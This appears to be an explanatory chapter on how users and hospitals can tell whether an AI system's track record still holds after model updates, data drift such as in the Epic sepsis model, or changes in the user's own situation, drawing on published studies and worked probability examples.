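Ordinary training takes no account of what the previous version got right. It minimizes a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on the cases the old version got right)

The developer chooses λ, which sets the extra penalty for mistakes on cases that the old version got right. At zero, training proceeds as usual, and at 1, these mistakes count double. As λ rises, the new version keeps more of the old one's correct answers but has less room to improve on other cases. In the three tasks, compatibility could at first rise a fair amount with little loss of accuracy, but each further gain reduced accuracy more. Training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old version was less accurate and its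 confidence was less reliable.

This seems an easy improvement for developers whose users have learned how a system behaves. But Bansal and colleagues tested the penalty on data, not on people, so they did not show how much it would reduce the drop in users' performance.

The penalty also treats all users alike. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor who specializes in moles on the face and uses a system whose update raises its overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% on faces. They tested giving extra weight to the cases in each user's own history, which improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average. In an experiment on predicting ten students' answers, the trade-off improved by more than 300% for one student but was slightly worse for three than with the ordinary penalty. Personalization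 helped most when a student's history was unlike everyone else's. It also requires building and testing a separate version for each user.

Another option is to keep the old version running. Sheng and Lu sketch a system that sends a question back to the old model when the new one seems likely to get wrong what the old one got right. This requires running two models, and its success depends on how well the system can predict those errors.

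### How people judge an update

People tend to assume that an update is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports a study of how to help people recognize updates that make an agent worse. The 280 participants watched a simulated agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. The software then offered an updated agent, chosen to fit the corrections. This happened five times. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

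One group was only told of each update, which took effect automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups compared the agents on the board its members had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the agents' scores differed most.

When an update made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, people who had watched the corrected board chose the right agent 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who had watched the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The corrected board was a poor guide because an update is most likely to help there. In the group that got updates automatically, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved it overall. People make the same mistake when they report an error to a provider,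 see that the next version has fixed it and conclude that the update is good.

Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration. They even thought the corrected board better showed how their feedback had changed the agent. A provider that chose update notices by asking users which they liked could easily choose the less useful kind.

However, the better demonstration isn't easy to provide. To find the most revealing board, the software had to run both agents on many boards and score them. A developer with a large set of medical or tax questions and their correct answers could do something similar, but few users could.

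### Beliefs that don't move

After an update, users also have to learn from the new version's mistakes. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on how people learn from an AI's mistakes, although the experiment involved no update. The 240 participants each did ten rounds of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each round they saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

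People left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of the 7,200 rounds. On average, they moved their estimates about half as far as they would under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence (a slope of 0.494, where 1 is a full response). Among the estimates that changed, the slope was 0.949. The average therefore combines many unchanged estimates with fewer that moved by roughly the right amount. Excluding the unchanged estimates naturally makes people look more responsive, and Biswas and colleagues present the 0.949 slope as a description, without claiming that people are nearly ideal learners.

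An unchanged number doesn't always mean a stubborn person. The benchmark in the study works like this:

new estimate = (S × old estimate + right answers) / (S + right answers + wrong answers)

Here S is the number of observed answers that the person's earlier opinion is worth. If S is 10 and the old estimate is 70%, one right answer should raise it to only 73%, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider for such a small change. But small changes like this don't explain every unchanged estimate. The people who never changed an estimate in 30 rounds saw results as surprising as everyone else did, and they finished about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for the rest.

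Even someone who applies this formula perfectly could be slow to notice an update, because the formula assumes that all the answers came from an equally accurate system. Suppose the doctor's experience with elderly patients counts as 200 cases, and the AI was right in all of them. The new version then gets 16 out of 20 right. The formula gives (200 + 16)/220, or 98%, when the true figure is 80%. If she knows about the update, she can give her old experience less weight. Counting it as 10 cases gives (10 + 16)/30, or 87%. So an announcement that the system has changed is useful even if it includes no details.

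A change of belief may not change what people do. Biswas and colleagues distinguish three problems: people's estimate doesn't move, it moves too little, or it moves but they go on relying on the AI as before. They did not measure the third problem, which would require following beliefs and decisions together. The possibility is still a good reason not to rely on surveys of trust after an update. The doctor might say in a survey that she has become more doubtful of the system for elderly patients and still follow it on every one of them.

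### Update opacity

Hatherley's argument about update opacity concerns a user who does notice a change. A doctor enters a patient's details and gets one diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a similar patient and gets another. The new diagnosis may be a correction or a new error, since adding training data can reduce a model's accuracy, and even the order of the data can alter the result. She has to reconcile her own judgment with two conflicting answers from what seems to be one system. She can also get conflicting answers on the same day if she works at two hospitals that update their copies separately.

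One objection is that human experts change their minds too, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley accepts that this can cause trouble, citing the confusion among hospital staff when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague can explain why her advice has changed, small additions to her knowledge seldom change her judgment drastically, and she affects far fewer decisions than a widely used AI system. The difference in the number of decisions affected is the strongest point, since many human experts aren't available to explain their advice.

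Hatherley considers seven remedies and finds a weakness in each:

| Remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Software that estimates why a model gave an answer | Covers only the current version, and can make even an untrained model look sensible |
| Published reports on a model's tests and limits | Developers often fail to revise them, and they are too general for a particular decision |
| Testing that the new version is more accurate | Measures the AI alone, when the results depend on how people use it |
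| Explanations of why two versions disagree on a case | Researchers have hardly developed them, and they would be approximate |
| A card describing what changed in each update | Impractical for frequent updates, and one more thing to read |
| More compatible updates | Less improvement, and no way to score them where the right answer is in dispute, as with sepsis |
| Models simple enough for people to follow | Possibly less accurate, though researchers disagree about how often |

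Hatherley thinks simple models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until something better is available. That is reasonable for a hospital predicting readmissions from a few dozen facts about each patient, but it doesn't help anyone who relies on a large language model.

Hatherley's definition also requires more than users need. Users can usually decide when to follow a system if they know where it has changed. The workers in the box game recovered without knowing why Marvin's errors had moved, and participants in Solomon and colleagues' study made better choices after seeing where two agents differed, without being told why.

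Ferrario and Hatherley partly share this view. On their account, a user doesn't need to know the full cause of a change, only enough to recognize what matters about it and act accordingly. Update opacity can then arise because nobody recorded the relevant information, because the user can't get to it in time, or because she can't use it once she has it.

Under one proposed rule, the provider measures several aspects of the system, such as accuracy and robustness, at launch and after each update. If the new measurements differ from the original ones by more than a set threshold, the provider informs users, even if the system still meets all its requirements. In the example given, an updated system for stroke patients performs slightly better overall but recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. Doctors would see a short banner saying that recommendations for patients over 75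 may differ from before, and could tap it for details.

Whether the rule works depends on what the provider measures. Suppose the threshold is five percentage points. If the provider of the readmission system tracks only overall accuracy, it sees a change of three points and sends no notice. If it also tracks accuracy on elderly patients, it sees a fall of 20 points and warns the doctor. The rule also misses some changes because it compares each update with the launch version. If a system changes a lot and later returns to its original behaviour, the rule would not require a notice of the return, even though users would have adapted to the changed version by then.

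### Whether it is still the same system

By Ferrario's criterion, the readmission system is still the same system after the update, because it does the same job under the same requirements and its old and new accuracy, 95% and 98%, both fall in the top level of Ferrario's toy scale. But the doctor's record with it is now out of date, so being the same system in this sense is not enough to carry her trust over.

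The system also doesn't have to stay at the same level for her experience to remain a good guide. Suppose a different update lowers accuracy from 91% to 89%, with all the extra errors among younger patients, whom she assesses without the AI. On the toy scale, the system drops a level and so counts as a different one, but her experience of using it with elderly patients is as good a guide as before.

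Ferrario could reply that the requirements were too crude. The theory allows more detailed ones, such as a limit on errors in each demographic group. If the system had to be at least 90% accurate on elderly patients, the new version would fail, and the criterion would give the right result for this doctor. But another doctor may rely on the system for diabetics, or for patients who live alone. To protect every user's experience, the requirements would have to rule out all new errors, and hardly any update would leave a system the same.

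The criterion is more useful for a regulator or a buyer, who can settle on one set of requirements, than for an individual user. For her, Bansal and colleagues' local question of whether the new version is still right in the cases where she trusts it is better, and much easier to check. If the doctor runs the records of 14 elderly patients whose outcomes she knows through the new version, she has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one error. The old version made no errors on such patients, so she would know from a single error that something has changed. With patients picked at random, she would need about 150 for the same chance, and one error among them would look like an improvement.

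## Hospital prediction models when patients and practice change

The doctor with the readmission system lost the benefit of her experience because the developer released a new version. A hospital model can also get worse without being updated, because the patients have changed or staff have begun to treat or test them differently. The doctors and nurses who use it are then relying on an outdated track record, without an update as a sign that something has changed.

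### Three kinds of shift

A prediction model takes a patient's measurements, x (age, temperature, blood tests), and estimates the probability of an outcome, y, such as death. Statisticians write this as P(y | x), the probability of y given x. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) sorts the changes in data that make medical models worse into three groups:

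- **Who the patients are (*covariate shift*).** P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A city hospital takes over some rural practices and sees more elderly farmers, but a patient with a given age and given test results is as likely to die as before.
- **How common the disease is (*label shift*).** P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Flu is more common in January than in June, but it causes the same symptoms.
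- **What the measurements mean for the outcome (*concept drift*).** P(y | x) changes because the link between the two has changed. Hospitals adopt a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A positive result on the old test almost always meant a heart attack, while the new test is positive in many other conditions too.

Label shift also changes the risk for a given patient, but by an amount that a hospital can calculate:

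new odds for the patient = old odds for the patient × (new odds of the disease / old odds of the disease)

If flu rises from 5% of patients to 20%, the odds of having it increase 4.75 times, from 1/19 to 1/4. A patient whose predicted chance of flu is 30% then has an actual chance of 67%.

The remedy therefore depends on the kind of shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recommends recalibrating a model when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining it when a new treatment changes what happens to patients. If only the mix of patients has changed, a model that was accurate for each type of patient needs no correction. But a model may be inaccurate for patients who were rare in its training data, such as elderly farmers.

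### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. The model's AUC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so its alerts rarely gave doctors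 useful new information.

Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Michigan's result was also fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65.

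The evidence suggests that the model had never worked well at Michigan, although people often cite this case as an example of drift. The Michigan patients came from December 2018 to October 2019, within about two years of the model's release and before the pandemic. A hospital that monitored the model only for changes could have found none and kept relying on it.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported far too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The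 share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that made the decision, attribute the false alerts to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 also causes fever, so this would be concept drift. This is plausible, but the alert counts can't confirm it because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from new patients or sicker ones, and some may have been correct.

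Michigan could act without settling this. Hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong care for a COVID-19 patient. Nurses also had little time to respond to alerts, whether correct or not.

### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same patients in four US health systems. The second version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Currey and Tarabichi had reported an AUC of 0.90 in 2025 for 35,076 emergency visits.

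Two other teams ran the second version silently, so that staff did not see its scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did so at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the general version, without local tuning, at three hospitals in the Boston area. These are the results under a definition of sepsis that all three 2026 studies used, known as Sepsis-3:

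| Study | Hospital visits | AUC per visit | AUC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

The per-visit figures are based on each patient's highest score, which makes the model look better than it does on the ward. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, from the whole stay. Nurses have to respond to alerts as they come, without knowing which patients will later develop sepsis. When alerts were counted as they came, about 24 were false for every true one. Many hospitals also mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53,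 barely better than chance, probably because early false alerts muted later true ones.

The definition of sepsis matters about as much. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores gave an AUC of 0.94 under the definition used for Medicare's quality reports and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. A hospital that switched from the first to the second between two annual checks would think its model had got much worse. Re-validation is informative only if the hospital defines the outcome and counts the predictions as it did before.

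A good result at one hospital is also weak evidence that a model will work at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to send alerts at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Dutta and colleagues found no drift at their own hospital between March and August 2024, which is reassuring but covers less than six months. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

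### How much an unchanged model declines

In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard kinds of model on data from health care operations, transport, finance and weather, and found a decline over time in 91% of 128 pairs of model and data set. The result shows that decline is common when nobody retrains a model. People sometimes cite it as showing that 91% of deployed AI systems get worse over time, but the study didn't measure deployed systems. A typical hospital couldn't say how many of its own systems have declined either, because most clinical AI tools never get a systematic re-evaluation after deployment, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026).

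The decline can also be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it used to. Whether that justifies retraining depends on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms.

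*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four AI systems in everyday use at a large health care organization, and provides some of the evidence that Vela and colleagues' experiment could not. The models and their alert thresholds stayed the same throughout the 18 to 24 months of the study. Kopanitsa measured the AUC and *calibration*, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome. The *calibration slope* should be 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

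| What the system predicts | AUC, before use and after the first six months | Calibration slope, same periods | Delay before the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| A bad outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

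During the first six months, the AUC of the intensive-care and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, but their slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have thought both systems were still sound. All four systems also came to overestimate risk on average. Because staff act when a patient's risk passes a threshold, a model that overestimates risk can put too many patients above it, even if it ranks them almost as well as before.

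Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsens first. That is clear for two of the systems, but the scan system's AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when its calibration slope was still close to 1. Some of the early decline may come from the move from tidy test data to live use, rather than from any later change. But all four systems got worse again after the first six months, which is harder to explain by that move.

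Changes in patient demographics were only weakly related to calibration, while missing and late data were related to it much more strongly. The intensive-care and sepsis systems increasingly had to make predictions before recent vital signs, laboratory results or nursing notes had arrived. These are associations in four systems at one organization, so they don't prove that missing or late data caused the decline. But the explanation makes sense, because a model trained on complete records has less information to use when a nurse enters the blood pressure an hour later than before.

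A change of record-keeping software can do similar damage in a day. The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when a hospital replaced the software that stored its data. The patients and their measurements were much the same, but the new program recorded them slightly differently. Changing how the model read the data solved the problem.

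### Updating when the data drift

One response is to watch the data and retrain the model when they change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, tried this on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model estimated each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on patients from 2010 to 2018, then replayed March 2019 to August 2020 day by day, as if the model were in use. The best version of their method worked roughly like this:

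1. Take the patients from the latest 14 days and run the model on them.
2. Compare the spread of its predictions with the spread for earlier patients. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which Gao and colleagues used to compare samples of text from language models.
3. If chance would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time, retrain the model on the previous 60 days of records. Otherwise leave it alone.

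Retraining in response to drift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The paper reports an AUC improvement of 0.44 over the unchanged model (SD 0.02, P = .007).

An AUC gain of 0.44 is startlingly large. AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or below, which is close to guessing. The same paper reports gains of 0.04 or 0.05 from training on data from several hospitals. The unchanged model may have performed that badly, or 0.44 may be a misprint. The study is decent evidence that retraining helped, but a gain of that size isn't a sound basis for planning.

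The researchers also tried many settings and reported the best ones, so a hospital that had to choose its settings in advance would probably gain less. Retraining can also make a model worse. When the researchers trained for too long on recent patients, the model lost some of what it had learned from earlier ones. Adding more data from community hospitals reduced its performance at academic hospitals.

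The comparison supports using a *triggered check*, made because something has happened, rather than a *calendar check*, made at fixed intervals. But the trigger came from a test that ran every day. Daily testing was practical because it needed only the model's own predictions, so nobody had to wait to learn which patients had died.

### Late outcomes and harmless changes

Waiting for outcomes is often too slow. If the outpatient system in Kopanitsa's study had begun to fail on 1 March, staff might not have found the first wrong predictions until late April. Hospitals therefore monitor a model's inputs and outputs, much as factories use control charts, and treat a change in either as a warning.

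The warning can be false. If a hospital admits more elderly patients and the model is accurate for them, its average prediction will rise but its predictions will still be accurate. In Toronto, the test detected a shift when the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones. The AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over but rose by 0.07 for younger ones, although a second measure of accuracy got worse for both groups. As with an alarm about a changed language model, someone still has to check whether the predictions are worse.

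The absence of an alarm can also mislead. Two of the Toronto hospitals adopted the more sensitive troponin test in February 2015, and the researchers detected no shift. The new test may have made no difference to predictions of death. But their method compares only the spread of predictions, so it would have missed a change in what a positive result meant for survival if the spread stayed the same. Concept drift is the most dangerous of the three kinds of shift because it can make predictions wrong without changing anything a hospital can see at the time.

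Averages over long periods can also hide a change. The researchers found no shift when they compared all the pandemic patients with earlier ones, but using the 14-day window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

Kopanitsa's results suggest watching for missing and late data. A hospital can see these problems at once, and they may be closer to the cause of a decline in a model's performance than patients' ages are. Finlayson and colleagues also want hospitals to make it easy for staff to report odd predictions. In Michigan, nurses' reports led to action within a month.

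### Predictions that change the outcome

Outcome data can be misleading about a model's accuracy even when they arrive on time, because staff act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without early treatment. Nurses watch them closely, doctors treat them early, and only 20 deteriorate. The model was accurate, but it appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates it to match these outcomes, similar patients will get a score of 20% next year. If alerts go out at 30%, nobody will treat those patients early, and 40 in every 100 will deteriorate instead of 20.

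Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient who would otherwise have had neither, and the patient may then count as a case of sepsis that the model predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this could have inflated the second Epic model's accuracy in their study. They doubt the effect was large, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the new model arrived and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

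Running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues did, avoids both problems, but it is much easier before staff rely on the model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Withholding alerts for a few randomly chosen patients would show what happens without the alerts, but a hospital that believes its alerts save lives will be reluctant to do that. Without such a trial, the hospital can at least record who received early treatment and avoid counting a prevented death as a wrong prediction.

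### Correcting for the wrong kind of change

A hospital that notices a real change can still make its model worse by misjudging what kind of change it is. When the US government introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to Finlayson and colleagues' supplement. The recorded death rate among these patients fell because doctors had begun to record the diagnosis more often, for milder cases. A hospital that mistook this for a surge in the disease and recalibrated its model to match would have raised every patient's predicted risk for no medical reason.

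An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients in a hospital have a fever. Bacterial sepsis affects 30% of them and 2% of the others, which makes 48 cases, and a simple model has learned exactly these risks. One spring, the number of patients with a fever rises to 300 in every 1,000. The hospital doesn't yet know how many have sepsis, and the rise has at least three possible explanations:

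| Explanation | Risk with a fever | Risk without a fever | Sepsis cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients with a fever are coming in, and fever means what it did before (covariate shift) | 30% | 2% | 104 |
| Sepsis has become more common and causes fever as often as before (label shift) | 86% | 22% | 411 |
| A new virus is causing fevers, and sepsis is as common as before (concept drift) | 10% | 2.6% | 48 |

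Statistical methods can estimate how common a disease has become from a model's predictions alone, but they assume label shift. If a virus is causing the extra fevers, such a method would raise the predicted sepsis risk for patients with a fever from 30% to 86%, when the real figure is 10%. Leaving the prediction at 30% would be a much smaller error. The method's estimated sepsis rate of 41% should make any doctor suspicious, but software that recalibrates automatically would apply it unless someone had configured it not to.

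Waiting for outcomes helps only partly. The hospital would learn that the model had predicted 104 cases of sepsis and that 48 occurred. The obvious correction, multiplying every prediction by 48/104, would fix the total and lower the predicted risk for patients with a fever to 14%, which is much closer to the truth. But the old model had been nearly right for patients without a fever, and the correction would lower their predicted risk to 0.9%, when their true risk is 2.6%. The recalibrated model would predict about 6 cases among them, and there would be 18.

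The hospital could have found out which explanation was correct by having doctors review the charts of 50 patients with a fever. They would have expected to find about 15 with bacterial sepsis if only the mix of patients had changed, 43 if sepsis had become more common, and 5 if the cause was a virus. In the meantime, the hospital could have switched the alerts off, as Michigan did.

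## When the user's own situation changes

Unlike a hospital, which can compare thousands of patients before and after a change, someone who relies on a chatbot has only her own questions to go on, and the change may be in her own life. Suppose the translator with the tax questions has used her assistant for two years and has asked it about medicines too. She was able to check 50 of its answers, and 48 were right. She has since moved to Portugal and is 24 weeks pregnant. The model, the software around it, the tax laws and the medicines have not changed. She now wants to know how to register as a freelancer in Portugal and whether she can take ibuprofen for her back.

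### Which past questions count

Her record suggests that the assistant is 96% reliable on questions like the 50 she checked. (With only 50 answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%.) Whether the ibuprofen question is like those 50 depends on how she groups them:

| Past questions she could count | Answers checked | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50 | 48 |
| Medicines | 20 | 19 |
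| Painkillers | 6 | 6 |
| Painkillers in pregnancy | 0 | – |

Any single case belongs to many classes with different success rates, so its probability seems to depend on which class one picks. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which one has reliable figures. For the translator, that class is probably medicines, at 95%. That figure doesn't help her, because none of those 20 answers had to account for pregnancy. She can tell that the class is wrong only because she knows that pregnancy affects which medicines are safe. Doctors advise against ibuprofen from about week 20, so the same answer that was right for her last year could be wrong now.

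She could also take this too far. If every difference put a question in a new class, she could never rely on a track record. Her pregnancy doesn't affect how the assistant adds up her invoices, and her move doesn't change which antihistamines cause drowsiness. Rechecking everything would waste time on questions where her old record still applies.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual. A provider with millions of conversations could measure accuracy separately for pregnant users and for recent immigrants. The translator can't do this, and even the provider's figure for pregnant users would average over women who may differ from her.

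For Raz, an adviser's authority varies by person and subject because it depends on whether someone does better with the adviser than alone. The move has made the translator's own judgment worse too. Suppose she used to get 80% of her tax questions right unaided, while the assistant got 96% right, but in Portugal she would get only 40% right and the assistant 70%. The gap has grown from 16 points to 30, so she has more reason than before to follow the assistant over her own guesses, although it has become less reliable for her. A Portuguese accountant may be better than either.

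### Ten new questions

The translator can test the assistant on the new kind of question by writing ten questions about medicines in pregnancy and getting the correct answers from a pharmacist. Suppose the assistant is either still 96% reliable on such questions or only 70% reliable.

A right answer is a little more likely if the assistant is 96% reliable (0.96/0.70, or 1.37 times as likely). A wrong answer is much more likely if it is 70% reliable (0.30/0.04, or 7.5 times). To combine the answers, she multiplies these ratios:

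- With 7 right and 3 wrong, the evidence favours 70% by 7.5³/1.37⁷, or about 46 to 1.
- With 9 right and 1 wrong, it favours 96% by 1.37⁹/7.5, or only about 2.3 to 1.

If she thought the two figures equally likely before the test, she should end up here:

| Right out of 10 | The evidence favours | Chance that the assistant is only 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96%, by 24 to 1 | 4% |
| 9 | 96%, by 2.3 to 1 | 30% |
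| 8 | 70%, by 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 7 | 70%, by 46 to 1 | 98% |

Ten questions are enough to reveal a large drop in reliability, but they can rule one out only if every answer is right. An assistant that is only 70% reliable will still get nine or ten right about 15% of the time. After nine right answers out of ten, she would need seven more in a row to bring the odds that the assistant is 96% reliable rather than 70% to about 21 to 1.

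The true figure may also be somewhere in between. An assistant that is 85% reliable has a 35% chance of getting exactly nine out of ten right, compared with 28% for one that is 96% reliable. Her result is therefore encouraging, but it isn't enough to show that the assistant is as reliable as her old record suggested.

She should test tax and medicines separately. If she mixed them, five out of five on Portuguese tax and two out of five on medicines in pregnancy would make seven out of ten, and she might stop using the assistant for tax even though it had answered every tax question correctly. The test is worth an evening of her time if she expects to ask dozens of such questions before the birth. If she only wants to know about ibuprofen, she should ask a pharmacist instead.

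### When a mistake costs more

A wrong answer could also do more harm now that she is pregnant. In 1992, the philosopher Keith DeRose described a man who plans to deposit his pay at his bank on a Friday. The queues are long, so he suggests coming back the next day. His wife points out that many banks close on Saturdays. He replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago.

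In a second version, the couple have written a large cheque that will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday. The wife reminds her husband that banks change their hours and asks whether he really knows. He is as confident as before, but admits he doesn't know and goes in to make sure.

The man has the same evidence in both versions, a Saturday visit to the bank two weeks earlier. Both of his replies sound natural, and philosophers disagree about why. DeRose thinks the word "know" has a stricter standard in some conversations than in others. Jason Stanley, in his 2005 book *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, argues that the stakes affect knowledge itself. On his view, the man knows the bank will be open when he has little to lose, but not when he has the large cheque. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, defends a broader version, in which a person's interests also affect what it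 is rational to believe and what counts as evidence.

As Weatherson acknowledges, many people find it implausible that knowledge could depend on a person's interests, which have no bearing on whether a belief is true. A large cheque doesn't make the bank any more likely to be closed. On the rival view, the man knows in both versions or in neither, and the stakes affect only what he should do.

The disagreement makes little difference to when the translator should check. Suppose the assistant were still 96% reliable on her questions about medicines, and that calling a pharmacist takes ten minutes and always gets the right answer. With a 4% chance of error, the call is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cause her more than about four hours of trouble, which is 25 times the length of the call. The wrong decongestant used to mean a bad night, which is well below that threshold. Now it could harm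 the baby, so she should call. If the assistant is only 70% reliable, the call is worthwhile even if a mistake would cause her just 34 minutes of trouble.

This calculation needs only the chance of a mistake and how much harm it would do. Stanley would say that because she is pregnant, she no longer knows what she used to know. His opponents would say that she may still know it but should call anyway. Their advice would differ only if she followed a rule of never checking what she knows, and it is doubtful that she should follow such a rule.

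### What the assistant remembers about her

An answer that is safe for most people can be dangerous for a particular user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), an exploratory study, collected advice on health and finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For highly vulnerable users, evaluators who didn't know the user's circumstances rated the answers 5 out of 7 for safety, while those who did rated the same answers 3. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies this idea to real conversations from four countries, rating each answer first on its own and then with a profile of the user's health and circumstances.

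So the assistant's information about the translator needs to include her pregnancy and her move to Portugal. Many assistants store facts about their users from one conversation to the next, but the facts hers has stored over two years date from before both changes.

In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well assistants remember their users, including whether they notice when a user's details change. In August 2024, the researchers held three to six short conversations with ChatGPT and then asked about them in a new one. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered 58% of 97 questions correctly, compared with 92% when the same model could read the full conversations. It usually saved a fact immediately but often altered it later, when it compressed its notes. These figures cover all kinds of questions, not only those about changed facts, and ChatGPT has changed a great deal since.

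LongMemEval also counts an answer as correct if it gives the outdated fact alongside the new one. One memory system scored 79.5% on changed facts when it filtered out old ones and 85.9% when it didn't, a difference that *Fortunate Recall* (2026) attributes to this rule. The rule is too lenient for the translator, since an answer based on both her old country and her new one could easily mislead her.

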